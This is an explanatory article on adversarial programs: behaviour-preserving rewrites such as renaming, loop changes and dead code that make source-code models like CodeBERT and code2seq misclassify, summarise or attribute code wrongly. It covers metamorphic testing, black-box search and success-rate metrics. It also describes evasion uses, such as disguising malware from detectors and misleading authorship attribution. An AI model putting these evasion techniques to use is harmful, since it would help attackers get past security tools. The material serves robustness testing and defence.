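# Black-box adversarial programs: testing source-code models with transformations that preserve behaviour

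## Models that read source code, and programs that fool them

A source-code model is a machine-learning model that takes program text as input and returns a label, a score or text. Developers and researchers use these models to look for security flaws and duplicated code, write documentation and repair bugs. Many of the models can handle a program correctly but get it wrong after someone rewrites it without changing what it does, for instance by renaming one variable. A rewritten program that causes such an error is called an adversarial program.

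*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorts the threats to code models into poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training; privacy attacks, which extract confidential information; and evasion attacks, which change only the input to a trained model. Adversarial programs are evasion attacks. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes a malicious use, in which a developer disguises harmful code so that a malware detector labels it benign. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the same rewrites as a stress test, because naming habits differ between teams and a model that works for only one convention is of limited use to teams that use another.

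Most of the research concerns six tasks:

- Functionality classification: given a program, name the programming exercise it solves.
- Clone detection: given two pieces of code, decide whether they do the same thing.
- Vulnerability detection: given a function, decide whether it contains a security flaw.
- Authorship attribution: given a program, name the programmer who wrote it.
- Summarisation: given a function, describe in a sentence or two what it does.
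- Program repair: given a faulty program, write a corrected one.

Summarisation and repair produce free text, so a wrong answer there is harder to define than a wrong label.

### How a program reaches the model

A neural network computes with numbers, and the simplest way to turn a program into numbers is to treat it as a sequence of tokens. The line `int count = 800;` has five tokens: the type, the name, the equals sign, the number and the semicolon. Each token has an index in a vocabulary, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers. Training adjusts the embeddings, so the one for `count` comes to reflect the kinds of code in which programmers have used that name.

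Other models take in more of the program's structure. A parser can turn the text into an abstract syntax tree, in which an assignment is a node with the variable and the assigned expression beneath it, and names are at the leaves. One can then derive a data-flow graph from the tree. Its nodes are the occurrences of variables, and its edges show where each value comes from. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) gives the example `v = max_value - min_value`. A reader can learn almost nothing from the name `v`, but the edges from `max_value` and `min_value` show what it depends on.

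A compiler uses a variable's name only to tie each use of the variable to its declaration, so replacing the name everywhere with an unused one gives the compiler an equivalent program. For a source-code model, the name is also evidence of what the code does, and it is usually informative, since most methods with "sort" in their name do sort something. A model that relies on names will therefore be right more often on ordinary code, but wrong when a name does not match what the code does. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes this as a tension between using informative names and giving the same answer after a harmless renaming. Representing code as trees or graphs does not remove this tension. Renaming leaves the edges of a data-flow graph unchanged, but GraphCodeBERT receives the token sequence, including the names, along with the graph.

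### From "count" to "nil"

Wen and colleagues show a short Java program that solves a beginners' exercise, "Shift only". The exercise asks how many times one can halve every number in a list before at least one is odd. The program takes the numbers one at a time, halves each until it is odd, and counts the halvings in `temp`. The variable `count` holds the smallest tally so far. It starts at 800, higher than any possible tally, and the program sets `count = temp` whenever `temp < count`. At the end, the program prints `count`.

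Wen and colleagues then change `count` to `nil` in all four places it occurs. In Java `nil` is an ordinary name, so the program works exactly as before. The model's answer changes from "Shift only" to another exercise, `*3 or /2`.

The new answer is wrong, as a reader can check by hand. In `*3 or /2`, a problem from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, each round of a game consists of dividing each number in a list by 2 or multiplying it by 3. At least one number must be divided, and every result must be a whole number. The goal is to find the largest possible number of rounds. Every round uses up at least one factor of two, and multiplying by 3 never creates a new one, so the answer is the total number of factors of two in the list. For AtCoder's sample list of 5, 2 and 4, that is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The Java program prints the smallest of the three counts, which is 0, under either name.

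The mistake is understandable, because solutions to both exercises can use the same halving loop. They differ in whether the program then keeps the smallest tally or adds the tallies up, and the renamed variable appears in the lines that do this. A person can still tell the exercises apart by reading the comparison in those lines, whatever the variable is called.

### A formal definition

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, state precisely what such an example has to satisfy. In slightly simplified notation, let C be the model and x a program with correct label y, and suppose the model gets it right, so that C(x) = y. Let V be the set of all programs that obey the rules of the language, I the set of legal inputs to x, and run(x, i) the output of x on input i. The adversarial programs for x are then

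A(x) = { x′ ∈ V : run(x′, i) = run(x, i) for every i ∈ I, and C(x′) ≠ y }

So x′ must be valid code, give the same output as x on every legal input, and cause the model to give a wrong answer.

A transformed program must be valid, and separately, it must produce the same output as the original. Renaming `count` to `temp` in the Java program makes it invalid, because the program already declares a `temp` inside the loop and Java forbids the second declaration. The corresponding C program still compiles, because C lets an inner variable hide an outer one of the same name. But the comparison now compares the inner `temp` with itself and is never true, so the program prints 800 whatever the input. If a model changed its answer for this C program, that would not be a mistake worth reporting, because the program's behaviour has changed.

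Testing also cannot prove that a rewritten program gives the same output as the original on every legal input, so researchers mostly use rewrites that preserve behaviour by construction, such as careful renaming.

Wen and colleagues use a slightly different definition of an adversarial test case, in which the model's answer to the rewritten program must differ from its answer to the original. This definition relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs must behave when the input changes in a given way. Testers can check it without knowing the correct label. The two definitions agree when the model labelled the original program correctly, since any other label is wrong. They can disagree when the first answer was wrong, because the change may be a correction, and for summaries, because two different sentences can both be accurate.

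### Why methods for images do not carry over

Researchers first studied adversarial examples in image recognition, where they are much easier to make. An image is a grid of brightness values, and an attacker can shift each value by an amount too small to notice. The model itself shows which way to shift them. Training a neural network means computing the gradient of its error with respect to its internal weights, and the same calculation gives the gradient with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method uses it in a single step:

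x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the model's error on image x with correct label y, and ε is a small fixed number. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the error, and the result is still an image.

Program text is discrete, so a name like `count` can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. A single wrong character can stop compilation, and a variable has to be renamed everywhere it occurs. Methods that swap words in English sentences tend to break these rules. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, a genetic algorithm that replaces words with similar ones, against a classifier of C and C++ programs. It changed the model's answer in 92.5% of cases, but only 11.1% of the resulting programs were valid, so its true success rate was 10.3%.

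Yefet and colleagues still found a way to use gradients. They represent a variable's name as a vector with one position for each name in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the current name and 0 elsewhere. They compute the gradient with respect to that vector and choose the name that, according to the gradient, would move the prediction most towards the answer they want. They then rename the variable throughout the program, and repeat the process if the model does not yet give that answer. Their best-known example uses code2vec, a model that predicts method names. It names a sorting method "sort" with 98.54% confidence, but after they rename the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicts "contains" with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused variable, `upperhexdigits`, without renaming anything changed the prediction to "escape". Across three model designs, in Java and C#, the method produced the attackers'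 chosen answer in up to 89% of cases, and some wrong answer in up to 94%.

This attack is white-box because it needs gradients, either from the target model (the one under attack) or from a similar one. In early 2020, Zhang and colleagues published a black-box alternative that needs only the probabilities the model returns. It proposes new names at random and keeps or rejects each one by Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard statistical procedure. These two papers set the pattern for later attacks.

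Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its parameters, gradients or training data. Each call to the target model is a query. With score-based access, the tester also sees the probability the model gives to each answer, and can tell whether a new name has brought the model closer to a mistake. With answer-only access, the tester sees only the final answer. Black-box methods matter in practice because, as Wen and colleagues point out, companies host large code models such as GitHub Copilot on their own servers and do not release the parameters. Yefet and colleagues note that an attacker can still use gradients by training an imitation of the hidden model on its answers, computing gradients on the imitation, and trying the resulting programs on the original.

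### CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5

Most of the research since then has used three small models. All three are transformers, the design also used in today's chatbots, and researchers train them in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of code without labels for any particular task. In fine-tuning, a researcher trains a copy further on labelled examples of one task, such as 62,500 Java programs sorted by the exercise they solve. The resulting classifier can do only that task, and it gives each possible label a probability.

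Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced CodeBERT, the oldest of the three. It has 125 million parameters and takes in code as a plain sequence of tokens. Its training data consisted of 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, all from public GitHub projects in six languages (Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby). In pre-training, it fills in masked tokens and detects tokens replaced with plausible substitutes.

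GraphCodeBERT adds the data-flow graph to the model's input. Guo and colleagues restrict which parts of the input can influence one another, so one variable in the graph can influence another only if a value flows between them. During pre-training, they hide some of the graph's edges and train the model to predict them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeT5*, built a model that can generate text as well as read it, which suits it to summarisation and repair. Its pre-training emphasises identifiers, the names that programmers choose. The model learns to tell which tokens are identifiers and to recover them when they are masked. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) builds a new classifier on CodeT5's encoder, the half that turns code into vectors.

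Wen and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of originally correct inputs for which the search finds an adversarial program. With a simple greedy search for new names, the rate averaged over four tasks was 40.4% for both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, so the graph did not give GraphCodeBERT the overall protection against renaming that one might expect. The average was higher for CodeT5, at 54.6%, as one might expect given its attention to names. But on clone detection CodeT5 was by far the hardest of the three to fool, with a rate of 4.3% against 23.7% for CodeBERT.

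An attack's success rate also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for a change that fools the model. On functionality classification, CodeBERT labelled 95% of the original programs correctly. Random names fooled it on 21% of the programs under attack, and the greedy search fooled it on 50%. The success rate excludes programs that the model misclassified before the attack, which made up more than a third of the test set for CodeBERT's vulnerability detector.

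Large language models are far larger than these three models and can do many tasks from written instructions, without being fine-tuned for each one. They answer in text, often without probabilities. Because of these differences, a success rate measured on CodeBERT is good evidence of how well a search method works, but only weak evidence about the models that developers use now.

Names still affect large models. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested whether language models can predict the result of running a program, a task in which names should make no difference. When the names of variables and methods were obscured, the share of correct first answers on the ClassEval benchmark fell from 85.7% to 76.1%. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports a smaller effect on recognizing known algorithms. Random names lowered every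 tested model's recall, the share of true cases found, by 4 to 5 percentage points. Both experiments removed informative names but did not search for the name most likely to mislead the model on a given program, as the attacks on the small models do, so their figures do not show how often such a search would succeed.

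## Deciding what must stay the same and what the tester can see

To count a model's mistakes, a tester needs a correct label for every program in the test. A company that wants to test a model on its own code seldom has any labels. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, and the problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is impractical.

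*Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a program that computes sines. Suppose it returns 0.4695 for 28°. Most testers can't tell by looking whether this is right. But the sine function repeats every 360°, so the program should return the same value for 388°. If it doesn't, the tester has found a fault without knowing the sine of either angle.

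The equation sin(x) = sin(x + 360°) is a metamorphic relation, and checking whether a program satisfies it is metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in a 1998 technical report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). They used the inputs and outputs of tests that a program had apparently passed to construct new tests that might expose an error the first ones had missed.

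Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define a metamorphic relation generally as a set R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of possible outputs, and n is at least 2. R contains the combinations of inputs and outputs that are consistent with a correct system. Tests of source-code models usually need only two inputs, a program x and its transformed version t(x), and the usual relation is

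C(t(x)) = C(x)

where C is the model, as before. The tester transforms the program, queries the model with both versions and compares the answers.

Once written, a relation can be used to test any number of programs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes a study of ordinary-language tasks that used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three large language models. The researchers examined 937 violations of these relations by hand, and only about 62% were real faults. In the others, the transformation might have changed the meaning of the text, or both outputs might have been acceptable. Terragni expects fewer false alarms with code, because compilers and test suites give a firmer basis for comparison.

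Passing a metamorphic test is weak evidence that a system works. A program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies the sine relation, and a vulnerability detector that labels every function safe never changes its answer after a renaming.

### When the answer changes and when it becomes wrong

A model's test results can differ greatly depending on whether the tester counts every changed answer as a failure or only right answers that become wrong.

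*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) tested three older models that predict a Java method's name from its body: code2vec; code2seq, which builds the name piece by piece; and GGNN, a neural network that processes the program as a graph. One test renamed variables one at a time to neutral names such as `var1`. These are the results for the largest dataset. The right-hand column is calculated from the published breakdown of right and wrong answers.

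| Model | Predictions that changed | Correct predictions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 42.1% | 17.4% |
| code2seq | 47.0% | 24.4% |
| GGNN | 31.9% | 5.0% |

Most of the changes were from one wrong name to another. The models had already named most of the methods wrongly, and their wrong answers were less stable than their right ones. GGNN is somewhat steadier than code2vec when all changes are counted, and more than three times as steady when counting only correct answers that became wrong.

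Comparing overall accuracy before and after the transformation can be even more misleading. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, asked language models to write assertions for hardware designs, which are conditions that engineers' tools can check automatically. One model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, had to cover 295 assignments in 40 designs. After Aditi replaced the names in the designs with neutral ones such as `id_000`, the model's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%, even though 31 of its 159 correct answers (19.5%) became wrong, because 60 wrong answers became correct. A tester would report 91 failures if every change between right and wrong counted as one, 31 if only newly wrong answers counted, and an improvement if only overall accuracy were compared.

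A changed answer is informative even when the tester doesn't have the correct labels. If two versions of a program have the same correct label and the model labels them differently, at least one of the model's labels must be wrong, though the tester doesn't know which.

Large language models can also produce different answers to the same question. Zheng and colleagues point out that differences in software and hardware can cause this even when the model is set to choose the most probable token at every step. A tester should therefore query the model several times with the unchanged program before attributing a new answer to the rewrite.

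### Which relation each task justifies

All of this assumes that the correct answer stays the same, and whether it does depends on the task. In functionality classification, the label describes what the program computes, so any rewrite that preserves the program's behaviour preserves the label.

Clone detection is nearly as simple. Rewriting one program without changing its behaviour doesn't affect whether two programs do the same thing. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrite one program of each pair and keep the other program and the label unchanged. But this argument depends on defining clones by behaviour. Some people use the term for code that is merely similar, and a thorough rewrite can make two programs less similar without changing what either does.

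In vulnerability detection, the label stays the same unless the edit touches the flaw. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, state this with a function g that gives the true label, 1 for vulnerable code and 0 for safe code. They distinguish two kinds of transformation of a program c:

- semantic preserving: g(t(c)) = g(c), so the detector should repeat its correct answer;
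- label inverting: g(t(c)) ≠ g(c), so the detector should change its answer.

A security patch is label inverting, but it may be a very small edit, such as an added check on input length. It may not change the function's output on any input an ordinary user would send. For this task, "the same behaviour" therefore has to include behaviour on inputs an attacker would send.

Testing both relations catches detectors that testing only one would miss. For example, a detector whose answer stays the same when a variable is renamed has not recognised the flaw if its answer also stays the same after the flaw is patched. Risse and Böhme collected about 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and the other half patched versions of the same functions. They tested six detectors that had done well on a standard benchmark, and on average the detectors were less accurate on these functions than random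 guessing.

Type inference, the task of working out whether a variable holds a number, a string or something else, allows edits that other tasks do not. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) replace 2 with 7, `"get"` with `"load"` and `true` with `false`. Each of these edits can change what the program does, but the correct types stay the same because, for example, 2 and 7 are both numbers. Bielik and Vechev call such edits label-preserving, as opposed to semantics-preserving, and use both kinds. A tester needs to preserve the correct answer, and preserving the program's behaviour is usually the safest way to do that.

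Preserving behaviour isn't always enough for summarisation, though. A good summary explains what a program is for, and often only the names reveal this. *When Names Disappear* gives the example of a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game and described its rules when it saw the original names, but gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid when the names were obscured. The second summary is less useful but not false, and a person who hadn't seen the original might write much the same.

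The size of the effect depends on how much the names contributed. On code from the ClassEval benchmark, where names are long and descriptive, obscuring them lowered the score of GPT-4o's class summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On solutions to programming contests, where half the variable names have about two characters or fewer, the score for its method summaries fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. A lower score therefore reflects both the information that the renaming removed and the model's failure to use what was left. A more defensible relation would require that the summary not become false. If someone renames a function that adds numbers to `compute_max`, a summary that says it finds the maximum is wrong by any standard.

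Such a relation is hard to check automatically, so researchers often use a cruder one. Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the summary's BLEU-4 score, which depends on the four-word sequences it shares with a reference summary, falls to zero. An accurate summary worded differently from the reference could also score zero.

Predicting a method's name raises the same difficulty as summarising the method. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, advise testing this task with transformations other than renaming, because names are legitimate evidence for it. By this standard, the renaming results above for code2vec, code2seq and GGNN partly reflect lost evidence, though the comparison between the three models still holds because all three lost the same evidence.

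In authorship attribution, the correct answer stays the same when someone else renames a program's variables and swaps its `for` loops for `while` loops, because the original author still wrote it. But the model can identify the author only by style, which these edits change. With enough editing, no method could recover the author from the text, and a wrong answer would then be little evidence of a flaw in the model. There is still a practical reason to require the same answer, because people use attribution to detect plagiarism and in forensic work, where the person they are looking for has good reason to disguise the code. A tester can reasonably require the model to give the same answer after light edits, but would have to justify requiring it after heavy ones.

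When the model writes code, its output should often change when the input does. If a tester renames `valid` to `id_000` in a hardware design, a correct assertion must now refer to `id_000`. Aditi therefore restores the original names before scoring, then checks whether the assertion's condition is logically equivalent to the correct one.

Program repair allows even more freedom, because very different patches can fix the same bug. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compares how often a model's patches succeed on the original faulty functions and on transformed versions, without requiring the patches to match. Replacing a chain of `else if` branches with nested `if` statements reduced the success of both Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. Renaming alone rarely reduced success, except for the smaller model Gemma-2-27B, but adding it to structural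 changes reduced success further.

### Access, goals and budget

A tester also has to decide what the imagined attacker can see. An attacker with score-based access can use the model's probabilities to guide a search, but one with answer-only access can't tell which of the edits that failed to change the label came closest to changing it. If the model returns only text, the tester needs a way to measure how much two texts differ.

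For classification, Duan and colleagues use the model's probabilities, and their search tries to lower the probability of the correct label. For summarisation, they use the model's text, and the search tries to lower its BLEU-4 score.

Most attacks aim for any wrong answer, but some aim for a particular one. A programmer who wants to remain anonymous only needs the model to attribute the code to someone else, while one who wants to frame a colleague needs it to attribute the code to that colleague. The second goal is harder because any attack that achieves it also achieves the first, but not the reverse. With only two labels, such as "vulnerable" and "safe", the goals are the same.

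Every query takes time and often costs money, so the tester should set a query limit in advance. Without one, the tester cannot tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better method or from more attempts.

Finally, the tester should say what other resources the attacker has. Duan and colleagues allow public collections of code, parsers and a separate language model that proposes rewrites. CODA, an earlier attack, takes its edits from programs whose label differs from that of the program under attack. It therefore needs a labelled collection and, as Duan and colleagues point out, cannot easily handle tasks without class labels, such as summarisation.

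### Who knows the correct label?

Published attacks tend to assume that the tester has the correct answers. The tester uses them to select programs that the model gets right, to guide the search away from the correct label, and to confirm that the new answer is wrong. Duan and colleagues state that the person running the benchmark holds the labels and reference summaries. They describe their purpose as controlled robustness testing, not showing that someone could attack a real service without labels.

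Some attackers know the correct label. Malware writers, for example, know their program is malicious and can watch the detector's probability for "malicious" fall from one query to the next. But an attacker who wants a misleading summary has no reference summary to compare with, so they can't compute the score that guided the search in the benchmark.

An attacker without labels can only try to change the model's original answer, and may unknowingly correct a mistake. A success rate obtained with labels therefore measures how easily the model makes mistakes, and may overstate what an attacker without labels could achieve.

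The attack success rate leaves out programs that the model already gets wrong. Vulnerable programs that a detector already misses need no attack to go undetected, so an organisation that wants to know how many vulnerabilities would get through has to count them separately.

### How researchers state their relations

Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published between 2019 and September 2024. They found that researchers use the terms metamorphic testing, adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation for much the same practice. Someone who searches for only one of these terms will miss relevant work, and studies with comparable experiments may not cite each other.

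All 45 studies tested robustness, mostly by the simple rule that the answer should not change. The most common tasks were clone detection and method name prediction, each in 29% of the studies. Authorship attribution and summarisation each appeared in 18%, vulnerability detection in 13.5%, and repair in 4.5%. Asgari and colleagues consider renaming unsuitable for one of the two most common tasks, although 86.5% of the studies used some form of it. They recommend designing separate relations for separate tasks.

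The measurements were just as varied. The review lists more than 60 metric names, many of which occur in only one or two papers. About 27% of the studies reported some form of attack success rate, and about 7% reported the share of predictions that changed. Few gave confidence intervals. These percentages are approximate, because the review gives the share of studies using the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, as 26.6% in one place and 35.6% in another.

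The review contains little about current large language models. CodeBERT appeared in 15 of the studies, GraphCodeBERT in 12 and GitHub Copilot in one. The 2026 experiments on hardware assertions and program repair start to provide evidence on these models, and both needed more than the rule that the answer must stay the same.

### Typical failures and worst cases

Asgari and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a form of metamorphic testing, which they are in the sense that every adversarial program violates a metamorphic relation. The two differ in how the tester chooses the transformed programs.

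In the most common approach, which the review calls one-pass, the tester applies transformations chosen in advance, regardless of the model's answers. The failure rate estimates how often the model would fail on rewrites of that kind. In an adversarial attack, the tester usually uses each answer to choose the next rewrite and stops at the first one that makes the model fail, so one such rewrite is enough to count the attack on that program as a success.

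Suppose a variable in a program can be given any of 100 new names, and three of them fool the model. A name chosen at random will fool it 3% of the time, but a search that tries all 100 will always find one that does. If every program in the test set is like this, a tester could correctly report a failure rate of 3% using random names or 100% using the search.

Bielik and Vechev write the worst case into their definition of robustness. A prediction counts as robust only if no valid modification of the program leads to a wrong answer:

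robustness = (number of samples with no harmful modification) / (number of samples)

Models that can decline to answer may also do so without penalty. With ordinary training, the five models that Bielik and Vechev tested predicted 82.6% to 89.3% of types correctly on the original programs, but their robustness was only 44.9% to 52.4%. The researchers searched for harmful modifications by trying up to 1,000 sets of renamings and another 300 changes of structure. Nobody can try every valid program, so a failed search does not prove that a model is robust, and the true robustness may be lower still.

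The typical case is usually more relevant to a team choosing a model for everyday use, because the team's developers will rename variables for their own reasons, without looking for the one name that causes an error. A fixed set of transformed programs also lets the team give the same test to several models, or repeat it after an update, as Terragni recommends. An attack that adapts to each model produces different programs for each.

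The typical rate still depends on the choice of programs and edits. In the study of method names, a method with three variables produced three renamed versions, so longer methods carried more weight than shorter ones. Methods that the models had named wrongly produced more than four times as many transformed versions as those they had named correctly. This helps explain why so many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

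A low typical rate is little reassurance in malware detection, or in any other use where someone gains from a mistake, because an attacker needs only one harmful rewrite and can discard the attempts that fail.

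## Choosing the program transformations

An attack can only find adversarial programs that its transformations can produce. Asgari and colleagues counted 121 transformations in the 45 studies they reviewed, many of them small variations on one another. Most fall into seven kinds, which differ in whether they change the tokens, the shape of the syntax tree, or the data flow (which values depend on which).

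### Seven kinds of rewrite

In each pair below, the first line is the original and the second is the rewrite. The simplest kind is renaming:

```
int count = 800;
int nil = 800;
```

Renaming changes tokens and the leaves of the syntax tree, but not the tree's shape or the data flow, so it mainly disturbs models that rely on names. The effect depends heavily on the new name, which can be a neutral one such as `var1`, a random string such as `Bq41wD71`, a name from another program, or a synonym. *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding* (Vahdat Pour, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses synonyms, for example replacing "find" with "search".

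Loop and branch rewrites express the same control flow in another way:

```
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) { sum += i; }
i = 0; while (i < 10) { sum += i; i++; }
```

Most of the tokens remain, but in a new order, and `sum` still depends on `i`. The tree changes more, because the first assignment and the increment move out of the loop's header. Models that use the tree are therefore the most likely to be affected. Testers also turn a `switch` into a chain of `if` statements, or split `if (a && b)` into two nested conditions.

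A more drastic version moves a block of code into a new function. This also changes the data flow, since values now pass through parameters. *LLMxCPG* (2025) tested a vulnerability detector with four transformations, and this one generally reduced its performance the most, mainly by making it miss flaws.

Expression and constant rewrites work inside a single statement:

```
if (a < b) total += 8;
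if (b > a) total = total + (10 - 2);
```

These edits add a few nodes to the tree and lengthen the token sequence, but `total` still depends only on its old value and a constant. They mostly test models that use tokens or trees, since a model that used only the data flow would probably give the same answer.

Declaration changes affect how a program introduces its variables:

```
int b = 0;
int b; b = 0;
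```

This change turns one statement into two, so both the tokens and the tree change, but `b` still gets its value from the same place. Some declaration changes require edits to much more of the program. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) presents 36 transformations for C++, 14 of which change declarations. One of these replaces a C++ string with an array of characters, and must also replace every call that depends on the type, such as `s.size()` with `strlen(s)`. Programmers have habits in how they declare variables, which makes these edits useful against authorship models.

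Reordering swaps statements that do not depend on each other:

```
a = b + 10; c = d + 10;
c = d + 10; a = b + 10;
```

Reordering changes the order of the tokens and swaps two branches of the syntax tree, but it leaves the tokens themselves and the data flow unchanged. It tests whether a model is too sensitive to position.

Dead-code insertion adds code that never runs:

```
if (a) { total = b; }
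if (a) { total = b; if (0) return 0; }
```

Inserting code keeps all the original evidence but gives the model new tokens and a new subtree. If the inserted code mentions the program's variables, the data-flow graph may gain edges too, so this kind of transformation can disturb all three types of model. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which rewrites hacking exercises to test AI agents, reuses the original program's names inside loops that never run. The reused names could make the code more confusing for the model, but the loops cannot change what the program does.

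Many researchers count added print statements as dead code, although these statements run. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, adds a line that prints "log" at the start of a Java method. The benchmark's tests check only the value the method returns, so the extra output does not affect them.

Finally, API replacement swaps one library call for another that does the same job:

```
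cout << x << "\n";
printf("%d\n", x);
```

The tokens and the subtree are almost entirely new, but `x` still flows to the output. The rewriting tool needs the type of `x` to choose the right format code, here `%d` for an integer. This may be one reason API replacement is rare. Asgari and colleagues found it in only 6% of studies, compared with 64.5% for dead code and 58% for control flow. They recommend using it more because developers often make such changes when they reorganise code.

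### Which edits do the most damage?

In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) tested eight transformations one at a time on two models that predict a Java method's name from its body. One model takes tokens as input, and the other, code2seq, takes sampled paths through the syntax tree. Every transformation except loop unrolling leaves a blank for a name or a piece of text, which the researchers filled either at random or using the model's gradients. The table gives the fall in F1 score, in points, from a starting score of 37.8 for the token model and 41.4 for code2seq.

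| Edit | Token model, random | Token model, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
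| Rewrite `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Edits that add text lowered scores the most overall. Unrolling a loop had almost no effect by itself, but it made other edits more effective. The choice of inserted name or text mattered as much as the kind of edit. Renaming a parameter at random lowered code2seq's score by 0.3 points, while choosing the new name with gradients lowered it by 4.7. A black-box test that tries one random choice per program is closer to the "random" columns, and a long search may approach the gradient-based results.

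Using the syntax tree did not protect code2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because a single edit can alter many of the paths the model samples.

This ranking may not hold for large language models. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) compared edits on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Five of the six models tested were more robust to statement-level edits, such as adding dead code or changing loops, than to word-level edits such as renaming. A tester who can't use every kind of edit should first try a few of each on the model being tested.

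### How a program becomes a search space

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*, built CloneGen, a tool with fifteen transformation operators. CloneGen first finds every place in a program where each operator applies. It then represents the choice at each place as one bit, with 1 for making the edit and 0 for leaving the code unchanged.

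Their example is a short C program that works out how to pay a sum of money with the fewest banknotes. It has these places:

| Operator | Places |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable or function | 5 |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | 4 |
| Reverse a comparison | 4 |
| Expand `i++` | 4 |
| Expand `i += 1` | 1 |
| Rewrite a constant | 18 |
| Split a declaration | 2 |
| Add junk code to a block | 5 |
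| Reorder independent statements | 2 |
| The other six operators | 0 |

The other six transformations turn `while` loops into `for` loops, `do` loops into `while` loops and `switch` statements into `if` chains, convert `else if` to nested `if` and back, and delete comments and debugging output. There are 45 places in total, so the bits can be set in 2⁴⁵ ways, or about 35 trillion. The constants alone contribute a factor of 2¹⁸, about 262,000.

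The number of possible programs is even larger than this, because a bit records that a variable gets a new name but not which name, and there are many ways to write 8 as a difference. Nobody can try them all, so later attacks differ mainly in how they search.

A few of these edits can make neural clone detectors fail. Zhang and colleagues took a program and changed one name, split some constants, swapped two lines, removed a comment and turned the `for` loops into `while` loops. They paired the edited program with the original, and with a second solution that uses division where the original uses repeated subtraction. Three neural clone detectors had recognised the original and the second solution as clones despite their different methods, but all three failed on both pairs containing the edited program.

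To find out which operators mattered most, Zhang and colleagues divided them into two groups and applied each group everywhere it fitted, without any search. One group had three operators, which add junk code, rewrite constants, and delete comments and debugging output. The other group had the remaining twelve. These are the detectors' F1 scores:

| Detector | Original programs | Twelve other operators | Junk, constants and deletions |
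|---|---|---|---|
| TextLSTM (tokens) | 0.991 | 0.890 | 0.691 |
| ASTNN (syntax tree) | 0.977 | 0.811 | 0.675 |
| TBCCD (tree and tokens) | 0.990 | 0.929 | 0.860 |
| Average | 0.986 | 0.877 | 0.742 |

The three operators did more damage than the other twelve together. Zhang and colleagues never tested the three separately, so the experiment does not show which was responsible. It also does not show that one such edit does more harm than one loop rewrite. In the banknote program, the three operators account for 23 of the 45 places, and filling those 23 adds a great deal of text. The result agrees with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' finding that added text is harmful, but much of the text these operators add is code that no developer would write.

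### Why an attacker cannot aim at a chosen point

We cannot narrow down the many possible edits by finding a point in the model's feature space that gets the wrong label and then writing the program that belongs there. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to the problem-feature space dilemma, where the "problem space" is the set of programs. A model converts a program x into a list of numbers φ(x), its feature vector. With images, these numbers can simply be the pixels. With code, changes to the program do not map reliably to changes in the vector, and changes to the vector do not map reliably back to changes in the program.

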